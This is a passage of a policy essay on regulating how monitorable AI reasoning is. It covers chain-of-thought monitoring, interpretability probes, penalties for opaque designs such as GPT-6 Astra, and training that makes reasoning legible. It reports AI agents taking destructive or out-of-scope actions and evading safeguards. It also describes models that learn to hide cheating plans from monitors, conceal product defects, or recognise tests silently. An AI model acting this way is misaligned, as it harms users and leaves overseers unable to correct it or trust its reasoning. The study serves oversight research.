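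Work in 2026 has deepened the results, but at a similar scale. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) found that a substantial share of the surviving weights can be explained individually, far more than in an ordinary model. *Sparse Transformer* (2026) acknowledges that its model's small capacity limits the range of concepts researchers can recover from it. Sparse training is a speculative way for a frontier developer to comply. Gao and colleagues suggest a less demanding use, training a sparse model alongside an ordinary one and studying only a narrow set of tasks, such as those involving deception. So far they have shown only that editing a feature in a small sparse model can produce the matching change in a small ordinary one.

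### Reading an ordinary model after training

Developers would probably prefer to interpret their models afterwards rather than redesign them. The cheapest tool is a probe, a small classifier trained to detect something, such as malicious intent, in a model's internal states. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026; full paper in the company's Transformer Circuits Thread) introduces a newer method that translates those states into sentences. One model converts an internal state into a written description, a second uses the description to rebuild the state, and both are trained to make the rebuilt state closely match the original. In an audit of Claude Opus 4.6 before its release, the method found cases where the model's internal states apparently represented the situation as a test but its written output didn't mention this.

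Such tools can address the question in the archive's lawsuit. Anthropic reports that Claude Mythos 5 sometimes took reckless or destructive actions in pursuit of a user's goals, and that its internal states indicated it was aware at the time that these actions were transgressive. An expert might look for similar awareness in the archive's agent, even if the agent had written nothing. With the model's weights and a full record of its inputs and outputs, the expert could, in principle, recompute the internal states, so nobody would need to have stored them. The law would have to make developers keep the weights and the record.

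However, the translated sentences are not a transcript of the model's reasoning. *What Claude Thinks But Doesn't Say* points out that they can contain false claims and depend on which layer the tool reads, so an auditor has to confirm them by other means. Researchers disagree about how much these tools add. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* reports that AI auditors were better at investigating a deliberately misaligned model with the tool than without it. But *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) cites a test in which a related tool gave automated investigators no clear advantage.

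Proving that something is absent is much harder. Barez and colleagues give the example of a team that examines 30% of a model's computation and reports finding no deception circuit, although one could exist in the other 70%. Even a careful explanation can be incomplete. In 2023, researchers explained how small networks learn a kind of abstract algebra. Others called that account incomplete in 2024 and proposed a different one, and in 2025 another team showed that both were incomplete. Frontier models are vastly larger than these networks. *Interpretability Can Be Actionable* (2026) calls the problem of verifying that dangerous mechanisms are absent "largely unsolved", even for models whose weights are public.

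A law should therefore accept internal evidence for specific claims, such as that an agent recognised a limit, if the method has a known error rate on that model. It should not yet let a developer give up readable CoT because an internal inspection found nothing wrong. CoT monitoring and internal evidence work better together. If a CoT monitor misses 20% of misconduct and a probe misses 40%, and their mistakes are unrelated, both miss only 8%. In practice their mistakes probably overlap, so the true figure would be higher. Probes need little enough compute for routine use, but they give only a coarse picture. More detailed methods can take thousands of hours of chip time on a model with only 9 billion parameters.

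### Naming a technique or setting a standard

Lawmakers could name an approved technique, such as readable CoT or modules that pass text to each other, or they could require a certain level of understanding and let developers reach it by any means. With a named technique, compliance is easier to check, and a small company can comply without a research team. But the technique can stop working while it is still in the statute, as CoT monitoring might if models continue to write down less of their reasoning.

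Scoring a wider range of techniques doesn't fully solve this. *Assessing Model-Agnostic XAI Methods against EU AI Act Explainability Requirements* (2026) translates the Act's duties into properties such as stability and level of detail, then scores explanation methods on each. It proposes the result as a compliance checklist for legal and technical teams. But the scores describe a method in general, so a method that gives stable explanations of loan decisions may reveal very little about an agent that writes software.

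An overseer can demand a good deal without specifying a technique. Cofone's *The Black Box is Usually a Choice* describes nH Predict, a tool that a UnitedHealth subsidiary used to predict how long elderly patients would need care after leaving hospital. According to a lawsuit, patients who appealed against denials won about nine times in ten, but fewer than one in 500 appealed. Both figures were damning, and nobody needed to look inside the model to find them.

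Error rates are useful for judging a tool like this because it makes thousands of similar decisions, but an agent's worst failures may be too rare to show up in them. If an agent misuses a password once in 100,000 tasks, an auditor would have to watch about 300,000 tasks for a 95% chance of seeing it once. For failures this rare, the regulator needs evidence about the agent's reasons as well as its results.

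Madsen and colleagues propose a partial standard for judging such evidence. They require an explanation to refer to things the model actually uses, describe them accurately, and state how much it leaves unexplained. It must also predict, within a set tolerance, what will happen if someone changes those things. One way to test such a prediction would be to rerun the archive's agent with a "staff only" notice on the page. If the agent logged in anyway, the claim that it had innocently misread the page would fail, whether the claim rested on a CoT, a probe or a list of concepts.

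A standard of this kind depends on how well inspectors check compliance. In the early 1990s New Zealand replaced detailed building rules with a code that let builders use any method that achieved the required result, such as keeping water out. Inspectors approved new designs without good evidence that they worked, and many houses leaked and rotted. PricewaterhouseCoopers estimated in 2009 that about 42,000 homes were affected, at a cost of NZ$11.3 billion. AI inspectors would be similarly tempted to approve an unfamiliar design because the developer's account of it sounded plausible.

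Australia's building code combines the two kinds of rule by setting performance requirements and listing "deemed-to-satisfy" solutions, which a builder can follow without further proof. An AI rule could likewise list a readable CoT, text hand-overs and a working monitor as acceptable for now, and remove them if tests showed they no longer revealed enough. A developer could still choose latent reasoning, but it would first have to pay for interpretability tools good enough to pass the same tests.

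## When would a penalty change a developer's design?

No law yet fines developers for opacity alone, so a developer that makes its model harder to read mainly risks its reputation. OpenAI took that risk with GPT-6 Astra in September 2026.

### The release of GPT-6 Astra

On 1 September, *The Information* reported that OpenAI had used recurrent depth in Astra, citing an anonymous source who knew about the model's development, according to Hashim. *Why are AI safety experts alarmed* (Kahn, 2026) notes that the technique could make the model cheaper to run at a time when many businesses were complaining about the cost of frontier AI.

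Researchers objected before Astra went on sale. Ryan Greenblatt wrote that the news, if true, "may be the single worst development for AI security/safety to date". Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, thought the company seemed to be crossing one of the industry's few red lines. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, a Washington think tank, called the design "potentially reckless", pointing to the role of chains of thought in the Hugging Face investigation. Several experts cited by Kahn had a milder objection. They worried less about Astra itself than about other companies copying the technique and taking it further.

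Pachocki replied that Astra's depth was within a factor of two of GPT-4's. GPT-4 could do little reasoning in one step, so his reply implied that Astra still had to write down much of its work on a hard problem. According to Kahn, OpenAI's researchers said they had limited the looped design to keep the reasoning legible. Pachocki's figure was somewhat reassuring about the design, but it didn't show how much reasoning Astra could do within that depth.

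OpenAI began releasing Astra on 3 September. Semafor's *OpenAI begins phased rollout of GPT-6 Astra model* (2026) reported that businesses got access first, to give them time to fix security flaws that the model might find. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), published the same day, disclosed the drop in monitorability but described Astra as better than GPT-5.6 Sol at staying within its authorised scope. In a simulation of more than 54,000 coding tasks, monitors flagged Astra for serious misbehaviour about half as often as Sol, although some of the difference could come from CoTs that give a monitor less to flag. OpenAI also extended monitoring to all outside use of Astra with tools, at what it called a "significant compute cost".

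Two Democratic senators then wrote to Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive. On 9 September, Senator Blumenthal's office (2026) published his letter asking why the company had deployed a less monitorable model weeks after its agents had evaded safeguards. The next day, Senator Chris Van Hollen asked what risk standard OpenAI had used to approve the release, and said it should stop offering the model to the public if it could not show that the model was adequately monitorable, according to TMTPost's *美国参议员致信OpenAI*. ABC News' *Senators from both parties question OpenAI on breach of AI startup* (2026) reported that he also wanted federal cybersecurity agencies to get the information they needed to assess OpenAI's models. He was asking for roughly what a licensing law would require, but a senator's letter carries no penalty, and Astra stayed on sale.

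Later that month, OpenAI did drop a release planned for October, GPT-6.1 Astra, because the model did not reliably stay within its scope and authorisation, according to *OpenAI scraps release of new 'Astra' model over safety concerns* (Parks, 2026). *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call* (Jackson, 2026) reported that some users promised to switch to Anthropic. Van Hollen's office pointed out that the decision followed his letter, but OpenAI's stated reason was the model's behaviour, not its monitorability. The company also planned to build later versions on the same base model.

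So OpenAI accepted a commercial loss when it found bad behaviour in tests, but released a model it knew was harder to monitor when its other tests looked good. This is decent evidence that reputation alone doesn't stop such a release, but much weaker evidence about design. *The Information*'s report appeared two days before the release, long after OpenAI had chosen the architecture, so the outcry came too late to change it. OpenAI may still have feared an outcry earlier, which could be one reason it limited the depth. Outsiders also don't know how much money the design saved, or whether it caused the drop in monitorability, which Raschka questions. A legislator therefore can't work out from this case how large a penalty would have changed OpenAI's mind.

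### A rule for the developer's choice

A simple calculation shows what that would depend on. Suppose a developer is choosing between a readable and an opaque design for its next model. Over the life of the model:

- T is the monitorability tax.
- q is the chance that a regulator or court establishes that the opaque design is opaque.
- F is the penalty if that happens.
- D is the accident liability that the developer avoids by monitoring the readable design.
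- E is the added liability from readable evidence, such as a CoT that a claimant's lawyer reads to a jury.

The readable design costs T more to build and run, and E more in court. The opaque design costs an expected qF in penalties and D in extra accident liability. A developer that cares only about money picks the readable design if:

T < qF + D − E

The qF term comes from Gary Becker's *Crime and Punishment* (1968), which modelled offenders as weighing their gain against the size of the punishment times the chance of receiving it. Rearranging the rule gives the break-even penalty, F = (T − D + E) / q.

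In an invented example, work costs $10 billion with an opaque design. The chance of establishing opacity is 50%. Monitoring avoids $0.2 billion in accident liability, but readable evidence adds $0.1 billion in liability. If the readable design costs 10% more, the extra cost T is $1 billion and the break-even penalty is (1 − 0.2 + 0.1) / 0.5 = $1.8 billion.

| Cost of the readable design | Monitorability tax | Break-even penalty |
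|---|---|---|
| $11 billion (10% more) | $1 billion | $1.8 billion |
| $30 billion (three times as much) | $20 billion | $39.8 billion |
| $100 billion (ten times as much) | $90 billion | $179.8 billion |

The last row matches the median guess in the informal survey of safety researchers.

Current fines could at best offset a small tax. With the other figures unchanged, the EU AI Act's maximum fine of $600 million for a developer with $20 billion in turnover would justify a readable design only if the tax were below $400 million, or 4%. In California, it would take 1,800 violations at $1 million each to reach $1.8 billion. Under the July text of the FRONTIER Act, fines for one continuing breach would take almost five years to reach that amount. These figures are also maximums for breaches other than opacity, so the actual F is usually even lower.

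Regulators have imposed larger fines for other conduct. Facebook agreed to pay the US Federal Trade Commission $5 billion in 2019 over privacy violations, and the European Commission fined Google €4.3 billion in 2018 for abusing its control of Android. In the example, a $5 billion fine would be enough to change the developer's design if the tax were 26% or less, but far too small if the readable design cost three times as much.

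A sales ban can cost a developer more than a fine and take effect sooner. On 12 June 2026, the US Department of Commerce ordered Anthropic to suspend foreign nationals' access to two models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic couldn't check its users' nationality in real time, so it disabled both models worldwide within hours, according to the *Senate AI Model Access Letter* (2026) from Senator Gillibrand's office. The department lifted the last restrictions on 30 June. It was reportedly concerned about a narrow way around the models' safeguards, not opacity, but the same kind of order could enforce a monitorability standard. In the EU, Article 93 of the AI Act already lets the Commission require a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall a general-purpose model, as The Next Web notes in *OpenAI tells House Democrats it is building automated shutdown capability* (2026).

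For a model that would earn $10 billion a year in profit, a six-month ban would cost its developer $5 billion. A ban would have to last about four years to cost $39.8 billion, but the model would be obsolete by then.

### Why the size of the fine is not everything

Raising q, the chance of establishing opacity, can work as well as raising F, the penalty. With a 10% tax, the break-even penalty is $9 billion if that chance is 10%, and $1 billion if it is 90%. The chance depends heavily on what a regulator must prove. OpenAI published the fall in Astra's monitorability, so a regulator could have penalised a measured fall without investigating, at least the first time. After that, developers would have a reason to test less, or to choose tests likely to show a smaller fall. Proving that Astra used recurrent depth would have been harder, because outsiders had only an anonymous source and Pachocki's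 one figure.

Ordinary accident claims do little to influence architecture, because D and E are usually small compared with T. In the earlier example of 100 ruined archives, a readable agent with a monitor cost its developer $10 million more than an unreadable one under ordinary rules of proof, but $60 million less under strict liability. To justify a $1 billion tax from that saving alone, the developer would have to expect nearly 1,700 ruined archives over the life of one model. Liability could still influence cheaper decisions, such as whether to run a monitor on a model that is already readable. It could also influence architecture if courts made developers pay for the risk of rare catastrophes, as Weil proposes.

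Timing matters more than the formula suggests. A developer that learns of the rule before training can avoid the penalty by spending an extra $1 billion. If it has already spent the $10 billion on an opaque model and can reuse none of the work, a readable replacement would cost another $11 billion, and the break-even penalty would rise to $21.8 billion. If a court first calls an architecture defective years after its release, the developer is therefore unlikely to replace that model, though it may design the next one differently.

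Companies also give less weight to penalties they expect to pay later. If a company discounts future costs at 10% a year and a case takes five years, the fine would have to be $2.9 billion to have the same effect as an immediate fine of $1.8 billion. The discount could be far steeper in AI. *An alien mind Jakub Pachocki warns us*, a commentary on an essay that Pachocki published after Astra's release, reports that he expects recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems, within a few years. A company that believes this may think a short lead is worth more than any fine it would pay afterwards.

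The formula also treats opacity as a yes-or-no choice, whereas a developer can choose how deep to make its loops. Suppose that doubling the depth saves $500 million, doubling it again saves another $300 million, and a third doubling saves $100 million. An expected penalty of $400 million for any looping at all would not deter the developer from looping or give it a reason to stop before the third doubling. If the expected penalty were $200 million per doubling, the developer would stop after the second, because the third would save less than it cost. It would pay $400 million in both cases but build a less opaque model under the per-doubling penalty. Economists call this marginal deterrence, and it is a good argument for tying a penalty to a quantity such as opaque serial depth.

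### What rivals do

How many customers a developer would lose by choosing a readable design depends partly on what competitors sell. A model that is 5% worse than an opaque version might lose few customers if every other model has the same handicap, but many if one rival does not. Trailing developers may be the most tempted to be that rival. Jackson argues that trailing companies such as Google, SpaceXAI and Meta have huge incentives to push past safety concerns.

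Suppose two developers face the same choice. These invented figures show the first developer's annual profit in billions of dollars.

| | Rival's model is readable | Rival's model is opaque |
|---|---|---|
| Developer's model is readable | 10 | 5 |
| Developer's model is opaque | 11.5 | 9 |

Without a penalty, each developer earns more with an opaque model, whatever the other does. Both therefore choose opaque models and earn $9 billion each, when they could have earned $10 billion each with readable ones. *Policy Options for Preserving Chain of Thought Monitorability*, by Delaney, Guest and Araujo, describes this coordination problem, in which developers might all benefit from monitorable designs but abandon them for fear of losing to the others.

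An expected penalty below $1.5 billion doesn't change either developer's choice here. An expected penalty above $4 billion makes the readable design the better choice even against an opaque rival. Between those amounts, each developer's choice depends on what it expects the other to do. With an expected penalty of $2 billion, a developer that expects its rival to stay readable will stay readable too, because switching would leave it with $9.5 billion instead of $10 billion. If it expects its rival to go opaque, it will also go opaque, because staying readable would leave it with $5 billion instead of $7 billion.

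Rumours are dangerous in that middle range. The commentary on Pachocki's essay suggests that he answered the reports about Astra so quickly because a misunderstanding could have started a race to the bottom on monitorability. If Google or Anthropic had wrongly concluded that OpenAI had abandoned readable reasoning, that belief alone could have given them a reason to do the same. Trustworthy information about architectures could more than halve the penalty needed to keep developers using readable designs. With a 50% chance of proving that a design is opaque, a fine of just over $3 billion would be enough if each developer could verify the other's design, compared with over $8 billion if neither could.

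### Who ends up paying

A penalty deters a developer only up to the amount the developer can pay. In *The Judgment Proof Problem* (1986), the economist Steven Shavell showed that people who cannot pay for all the harm they might cause tend to take too little care. If the developer in the first example could pay at most $15 billion before going bankrupt, a $39.8 billion fine would deter it no more than a $15 billion one. The developer would then choose the readable design only if the tax were below $7.6 billion. A government may also hesitate to bankrupt a company whose models its hospitals and armed forces use, and developers will account for that when they estimate q.

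The same limit applies to accidents. A developer with $15 billion has no financial reason to treat a possible $1 trillion disaster as worse than a $15 billion one. Shavell's proposed remedies include minimum asset requirements, compulsory insurance, and regulation that applies before any harm occurs.

Insurance can weaken or strengthen the incentive, depending on how insurers set premiums. If every AI developer paid the same premium, each would bear almost none of the extra liability from an opaque design. If premiums depended on the design, a developer would pay for opacity every year, even if no accident occurred. For example, an insurer that expected $160 million in claims from an unmonitored agent and $100 million from a monitored one could charge $60 million more to insure the unmonitored agent. However, insurers base such prices on long records of past claims, and frontier agents have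 a short record that each new model makes partly obsolete. Developers would also have to pay some penalties themselves, because some states, including New York and California, do not let insurers cover punitive damages.

Sometimes the customer is liable instead. The surveying firm might have to pay the archive for the ruined server because it gave the agent unrestricted internet access. The developer would then bear some of the loss only if customers could tell which agents were readable and paid more for them. *Liability for Robots II* (Guerra, Parisi and Pi, 2022) models a rule under which operators and victims pay for accidents caused by their own negligence, and the manufacturer pays when nobody was negligent. The manufacturer can reduce those remaining costs only by making a safer robot, so the rule encourages research into better designs. Applied to AI agents, the rule would put the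 cost of unexplained accidents on the developer, the only party that can choose the architecture. But it would reward any way of preventing accidents, including ones that leave the model unreadable.

### Models that a penalty would not reach

A developer could keep its most capable model, an opaque one, inside the company to write code and run experiments, and sell a smaller readable one. Neither a licence for public release nor a purchasing rule would cover the internal model, because it is never released or sold. This gap is serious because latent reasoning might benefit the company most in internal use, by speeding up research on its next model. Keeping a model internal also doesn't keep outsiders safe. Jackson attributes a flood of incidents, in which OpenAI's agents targeted other organisations, to the company's failure to secure its models internally. A rule meant to influence architecture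 would therefore have to apply from when a developer starts using a model, or even from the start of training.

For open-weight models, a penalty on businesses that deploy opaque agents would probably do more than one on the original developer. Once the weights are published, anyone can retrain the model to write less, or connect several copies so that they exchange caches instead of sentences. The original developer may have complied fully, and whoever made the changes may be anonymous or have no money. A fine based on turnover is also weak against an organisation that gives its model away. The EU's revised Product Liability Directive doesn't apply to free and open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity, though a company that builds such software into a product it sells can still be liable.

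A developer can also leave a jurisdiction. In 2024 Meta said it would withhold a new Llama model from the EU because it found the regulatory environment unpredictable. If a developer expects $3 billion in profit from a market, it will leave rather than pay more than $3 billion in tax and penalties there, unless the jurisdiction can punish it in some other way. One medium-sized market therefore can't force a developer to triple its costs.

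But a penalty might succeed if the tax is small, and its effect could spread beyond the EU. Training a separate model for each market is expensive, so a developer that must build a readable model for the EU may sell the same one everywhere. The legal scholar Anu Bradford calls this the Brussels effect. It would be weaker if the developer could train one model and cheaply add or remove the opaque part, for example by switching agents from text to caches.

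### Three ways to coordinate

Delaney and colleagues describe three ways to preserve readable reasoning: voluntary agreements between companies, domestic policy, and international agreements. Which is necessary depends on how large the tax is compared with the benefit to society of keeping models monitorable. They also sketch methods for verifying compliance that could work with all three.

A voluntary agreement is the quickest to set up, and might work if the tax were close to zero. In the two-developer example, it would help each company believe that the other was keeping its reasoning readable. But each could still gain $1.5 billion by secretly breaking the agreement, so it would need inspections and some consequence for cheating. Astra is a bad sign, since the industry already had what Adler called a red line and could not agree afterwards on whether OpenAI had crossed it. An agreement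 could also break competition law. In 2021 the European Commission fined Volkswagen and BMW €875 million for agreeing with Daimler not to compete on cleaning diesel emissions better than the law required. An agreement to keep reasoning readable would have a much better purpose, but its members would still be agreeing not to use a cheaper technology, so they would probably want a regulator's approval first.

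Domestic law can impose the penalty that a voluntary agreement lacks, and can apply it to companies that would never have signed. It suits a moderate tax if most of the strongest competitors sell in the country. If the tax were large and a leading rival operated mainly abroad, a national penalty could shift the opaque work to that rival instead of preventing it. The remaining option is an international agreement, probably including at least the United States and China. This would be the hardest option to negotiate. It would also be the hardest to verify, because each government would have to let others learn about the architecture of models it may consider vital to its security.

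Three of the paper's recommendations would be useful whatever the tax turns out to be. Developers would improve their monitorability tests and publish the results in system cards. Governments would build the capacity to verify compliance before deciding on a policy. Outside researchers would look for ways to monitor and control the next generation of architectures, in case the current ones disappear. OpenAI largely followed the first recommendation with Astra. Under Europe's code of practice, developers must file such a report with the AI Office, as TNW pointed out. Senators and researchers learned what had happened from OpenAI's publication, but the model was already on sale by then.

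In their full paper, Delaney, Guest and Araujo also worry that a brief restraint on latent reasoning could end in a sudden jump in capability. Suppose small-scale research makes latent reasoning 50% more efficient each year relative to written reasoning, while a rule keeps it out of frontier models. If the rule collapses after three years, developers could adopt a design about 3.4 times as efficient (1.5 × 1.5 × 1.5) all at once. Without the rule, they would have adopted it in smaller steps, and overseers would have had some practice with each step before the next.

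By the same arithmetic, the restraint becomes less stable the longer it lasts. In the first example, a $2 billion fine is enough while the readable design costs 10% more than the opaque one. If the readable design comes to cost three times as much, the break-even penalty rises to $39.8 billion, and the old fine is far too small to deter a switch. The first company to switch would also gain far more than it would have at the start.

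This is a serious objection to a fixed penalty with no plan for what follows, though it may overstate the jump. Latent designs that work in small experiments often need years of engineering before they work at frontier scale, and developers can't do much of that engineering while a rule forbids large training runs. The years of restraint would also help if researchers used them to learn how to read latent states. A legislature could reduce the danger by raising the penalty as the gap widens, and by relaxing the limit on opaque serial depth in small steps, taking each step only after monitoring tools had passed tests on models at the new depth.

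## How could a regulator tell real reasoning from explanations for show?

A developer facing a large penalty for opacity can build a model whose reasoning people can follow, or make an opaque model look readable. Suppose the readable model costs an extra $1 billion and the pretence costs $20 million. Both avoid the opacity penalty, so increasing it doesn't favour the readable model over the pretence. Only a separate risk of punishment for pretending can do that. If a regulator has a 20% chance of exposing the pretence, the punishment must exceed $4.9 billion to make the readable model cheaper on average. If better inspections raise that chance to 70%, the punishment only needs to exceed $1.4 billion.

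Many explanations for show come from ordinary office routine, a statistical method that favours a flattering account, or the way developers train their models, rather than from a plan to deceive anyone.

### Compliance on paper

The Civil Rights Act of 1964 banned discrimination at work but did not make clear what employers had to do to comply. In *Legal Ambiguity and Symbolic Structures* (1992), the sociologist Lauren Edelman described how employers created equal-opportunity offices, written policies and grievance procedures as visible signs that they took the law seriously. Some of these measures helped workers, but others were mostly symbolic, because a company can open an equal-opportunity office without giving it any power over hiring.

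Courts then began to accept the symbols as evidence. *When Organizations Rule* (Edelman et al., 2011) analysed 1,024 federal employment discrimination opinions from 1965 to 1999 and found that judges increasingly deferred to employers' procedures without examining whether they worked. A company could therefore strengthen its defence with a grievance procedure that rarely helped anyone.

A law on monitorability could have the same problem, because "monitorable" is at least as vague as "discrimination" was in 1964. The developer whose agent ruined the archive's server might show the court a monitoring team, a published policy and a yearly report. A judge who can't evaluate a CoT monitor may settle for checking that the company has one. The court would learn more by asking how many alerts the monitor raised last year, how many of them staff investigated, and whether an alert had ever stopped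 an agent or delayed a release.

### A fair-looking account of a biased model

An explanation can closely match a model's decisions and still hide that the model treats one group worse than another. In *Fairwashing*, Aïvodji and colleagues (2019) searched automatically for short lists of rules that reproduced most of an unfair model's decisions but looked much fairer. They found such lists for models trained on real data about income and criminal reoffending.

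An explanation can match most of a model's decisions and still hide discrimination. Suppose a lender's model approves 300 of 500 men (60%) and 200 of 500 women (40%). The lender then publishes a simple set of rules as its explanation, and these agree with the model on 900 of the 1,000 applicants. For the other 100, the rules reject 50 men whom the model approved and approve 50 women whom it rejected. The rules therefore approve 250 men and 250 women, which removes the gap. The lender can truthfully call its explanation 90% accurate, even though the remaining 10% contains all the discrimination.

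A regulator with the lender's actual decisions could find the gap in minutes by counting approvals, but one with only the explanation and its accuracy figure would find nothing wrong. Summaries of an agent's reasoning can mislead a regulator in the same way. Davies and Bearman mention a better practice, used in a recent OpenAI report on a misbehaving agent, of printing plain-language versions of hard-to-read CoTs beside the originals.

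### What happens when training punishes bad thoughts

Training can also produce explanations for show. In *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior*, Baker and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) found that a coding agent learned to hide its plans to cheat when it was penalized for them too often. By the end of training, the monitor missed most of the cheating.

The penalty applied to the text, and a model can avoid it either by not cheating or by not writing about cheating. Training reinforces whichever is easier to learn. A law that fined developers for each incriminating CoT would create the same pressure indirectly, because developers would want those sentences gone. Korbak and colleagues point out that the pressure can build up even if no single training run penalises the CoT. Even if a developer uses its monitor only to find and repair tasks that allow cheating, doing this over many runs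 could favour models whose CoTs contain less for the monitor to detect.

A regulator should not use the number of incriminating chains of thought to measure compliance. A low number could mean that the model behaves well or that it has stopped writing down its misbehaviour.

### When graders see the reasoning by accident

Leading developers say they try to avoid this kind of training. Korbak, Carroll and Baker, writing for OpenAI, referred to the company's "ongoing commitment" not to apply optimisation pressure directly to the CoTs of its frontier reasoning models. They also said OpenAI would start reporting CoT controllability with GPT-5.4 Thinking. OpenAI later found that some graders (models whose scores determine the reward) could read the CoT during part of that model's training.

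Anthropic has had similar accidents. It reported that an error during the training of Claude Mythos Preview gave the reward code access to the CoT in about 8% of reinforcement-learning episodes. The affected tasks were operating a computer through its screen, office work, and some science and maths. Anthropic does not know whether the error significantly changed how Mythos Preview reasons. The same error affected Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* lists two other incidents. One was a separate, much smaller error in Opus 4.6, and the other, in Opus 4, seems to have happened because Anthropic had not clearly decided whether to keep CoTs away from graders.

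It is hard to tell whether such accidents do any damage. According to Redwood Research's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”*, the affected grader scored 1.5% of GPT-5.4 Thinking's training attempts. OpenAI found that seeing the CoT had no easily measured effect on the grader's scores, and that the model's monitorability stayed fairly constant during that stage. The reviewer mostly agreed with OpenAI that serious harm was unlikely, but described a case the evidence can't rule out. Suppose the model mentioned a goal of gaining power in 0.1% of the affected attempts, and the grader marked down only those. That would be 15 in every million training attempts, too few to show up in an average but possibly enough to teach the model to stop mentioning the goal. The reviewer put the chance that the training suppressed something like this at perhaps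 3%.

Whether 15 in a million is enough depends on the total amount of training, which OpenAI keeps confidential for commercial reasons. The reviewer found OpenAI's account reasonable for readers who give the company the benefit of the doubt, but "absolutely not convincing" for readers who assume that it selected its evidence. A regulator deciding on a penalty would have to make the same assumption as the skeptical readers, and so would need the confidential figure.

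Inspectors could look for this mistake directly. Redwood Research suggests taking 100 random examples of the exact input to the reward code and checking them for CoT. If an error affects 8% of episodes, a sample of that size has a 99.98% chance of including at least one affected episode. The smaller error in Opus 4.6 affected fewer than one in 10,000 episodes, so the same sample would have had at most a 1% chance of catching it, and an inspector would have needed at least 30,000 examples for a 95% chance. A second test, which is easier to automate, is to change only the CoT in a recorded episode and check whether the reward changes. Redwood Research guesses that setting up a process to catch most such errors before training would have taken Anthropic a couple of person-weeks.

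Both tests require access to the developer's training systems, even for well-informed outsiders. For example, the same post praised OpenAI for apparently keeping its models' CoTs free of this pressure, before OpenAI disclosed its own accident.

Finding no leaked CoTs wouldn't prove that the CoT is trustworthy, either. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research suspects that the accidents are not the main reason Anthropic's models write out less of their reasoning than OpenAI's do, and puts more weight on indirect pressure from training on final answers. *Reward Misspecification Degrades Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026) identifies another cause, which is rewards that don't accurately capture what the developer wants. An inspector searching for leaked CoTs would miss this problem.

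### Rewarding informative reasoning instead

If penalising bad CoTs teaches models to hide things, rewarding informative ones might do the opposite. *Monitorability Is Trainable*, the proposal for an extra stage at the end of training, takes this approach. Bakker and Anwar have the model attempt the same task several times, then score each CoT by how much it helps to predict the output that followed it:

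Score = [log P(output given its own CoT) − log (average P(output given each CoT))] ÷ length of output

Suppose the coding agent attempts the refund task four times and edits the test in one of them. The model assigns that edit a probability of 0.8 given the CoT from the same attempt, and 0.4, 0.2 and 0.2 given the CoTs from the other three. The average of all four is 0.4, so the CoT from the attempt with the edit doubles the edit's probability relative to that average, which gives a score of 1 bit before dividing by length. If all four CoTs had been equally vague, the probabilities would have been the same and the score would have been zero.

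Two other features make the method harder to satisfy with empty text. It concentrates on the less informative CoTs, so a model can't raise its score by improving CoTs that were already good. It also limits how much the model's output after a given CoT can differ from what the original model would have produced. Without that limit, a model could raise its score by giving ordinary words a private meaning.

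Bakker and Anwar tested the method on three models with deliberately damaged CoTs. They had trained the first, an open model with about 120 billion parameters, to write shorter CoTs. Its monitorability on hard science questions, as rated by another model, fell from 3.79 to 3.48 out of 4. The extra training recovered 56% of that loss and kept 80% of the reduction in tokens. On competition maths, it recovered only 24% of the loss. These changes are small, and the damaged model already scored well.

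The other two tests are more relevant to explanations for show:

| Damaged model | Measure | Before extra training | After extra training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coding model trained to evade a monitor | Share of attempts that cheat | 86.3% | 26.6% |
| Coding model trained to evade a monitor | Share of cheating the monitor catches | 1.4% | 37.4% |
| Customer-support model taught to conceal product defects | Share of answers that deny a real defect | 55.6% | 24.5% |
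| Customer-support model taught to conceal product defects | Share of denials the monitor catches | 39.5% | 93.1% |

Combining each pair of rows shows how often misconduct gets past the monitor. This fell from about 85% of attempts to 17% for the coding model, and from about 34% of answers to 2% for the customer-support model. Much of the improvement came from better behaviour, because the training made honest reasoning and the honest actions that follow from it more common. The limit on changing the outputs also reduced false alarms. The monitor wrongly flagged 20% of the coding model's honest attempts without the limit and 4% with it.

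The customer-support model is also a warning for lawmakers. Its CoT became harder to monitor after it was trained on documents that described a CoT monitor and a threat of shutdown, although none of the documents contained an example of concealed reasoning. Developers train models on huge amounts of public text, which will include news about penalties for incriminating CoTs.

This score probably wouldn't work as a legal target, because a perfectly honest model can score zero. If an agent always refuses to edit the test, every CoT predicts the refusal equally well, so none is more informative than the average. A rule with a minimum score would punish that agent for being consistent. The score also measures how informative a CoT is to the model that wrote it, so a private code could score highly even if no person can read it. To rule that out, an inspector would need the model's weights and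 an earlier version for comparison. Bakker and Anwar haven't tested whether the gains last through further training or new pressure to evade a monitor, so a certificate might be out of date by the time the model went on sale. Regulators could encourage developers to use the method, then judge the result with different tests.

*Learning to Be Monitored* (2026) takes a different approach that would be riskier to copy into law. The model earns 4 points when the monitor correctly detects a target behaviour, loses 2 when the monitor misses the behaviour or wrongly reports it, and earns nothing when the monitor correctly finds no such behaviour. On those numbers alone, a model does better by misbehaving openly than by behaving well. A law that offered large discounts for incriminating CoTs and nothing for clean records would have the same flaw. The method also relies on one fixed monitor, so a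 model could learn to satisfy that particular monitor.

### Counting the steps between readable words

Opaque serial depth avoids some of these problems because it measures the model's design and doesn't depend on what the model writes. Brown-Cohen and colleagues count the simple operations that must happen one after another. Multiplying a thousand pairs of numbers counts as one step, because a computer can do all the multiplications at once. Adding up the thousand results takes ten steps, because the computer has to add them in pairs, then add those sums in pairs, and so on.

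The smallest Gemma 3 model analyzed has 26 layers. Twenty-two of them can use at most the last 512 tokens and take 169 steps each. The other four can use all the preceding text and take 181 steps each. The table compares this model with a hypothetical version that runs the same layers four times before writing each token.

| Part of the computation | Ordinary model | Looped model |
|---|---|---|
| 22 layers with a short view | 22 × 169 = 3,718 | 4 × 3,718 = 14,872 |
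| 4 layers with a full view | 4 × 181 = 724 | 4 × 724 = 2,896 |
| Steps before and after the layers | 48 | 48 |
| Total | 4,490 | 17,816 |

A limit of 10,000 steps would allow the first design and forbid the second. Free software from Brown-Cohen and colleagues can count the steps within seconds.

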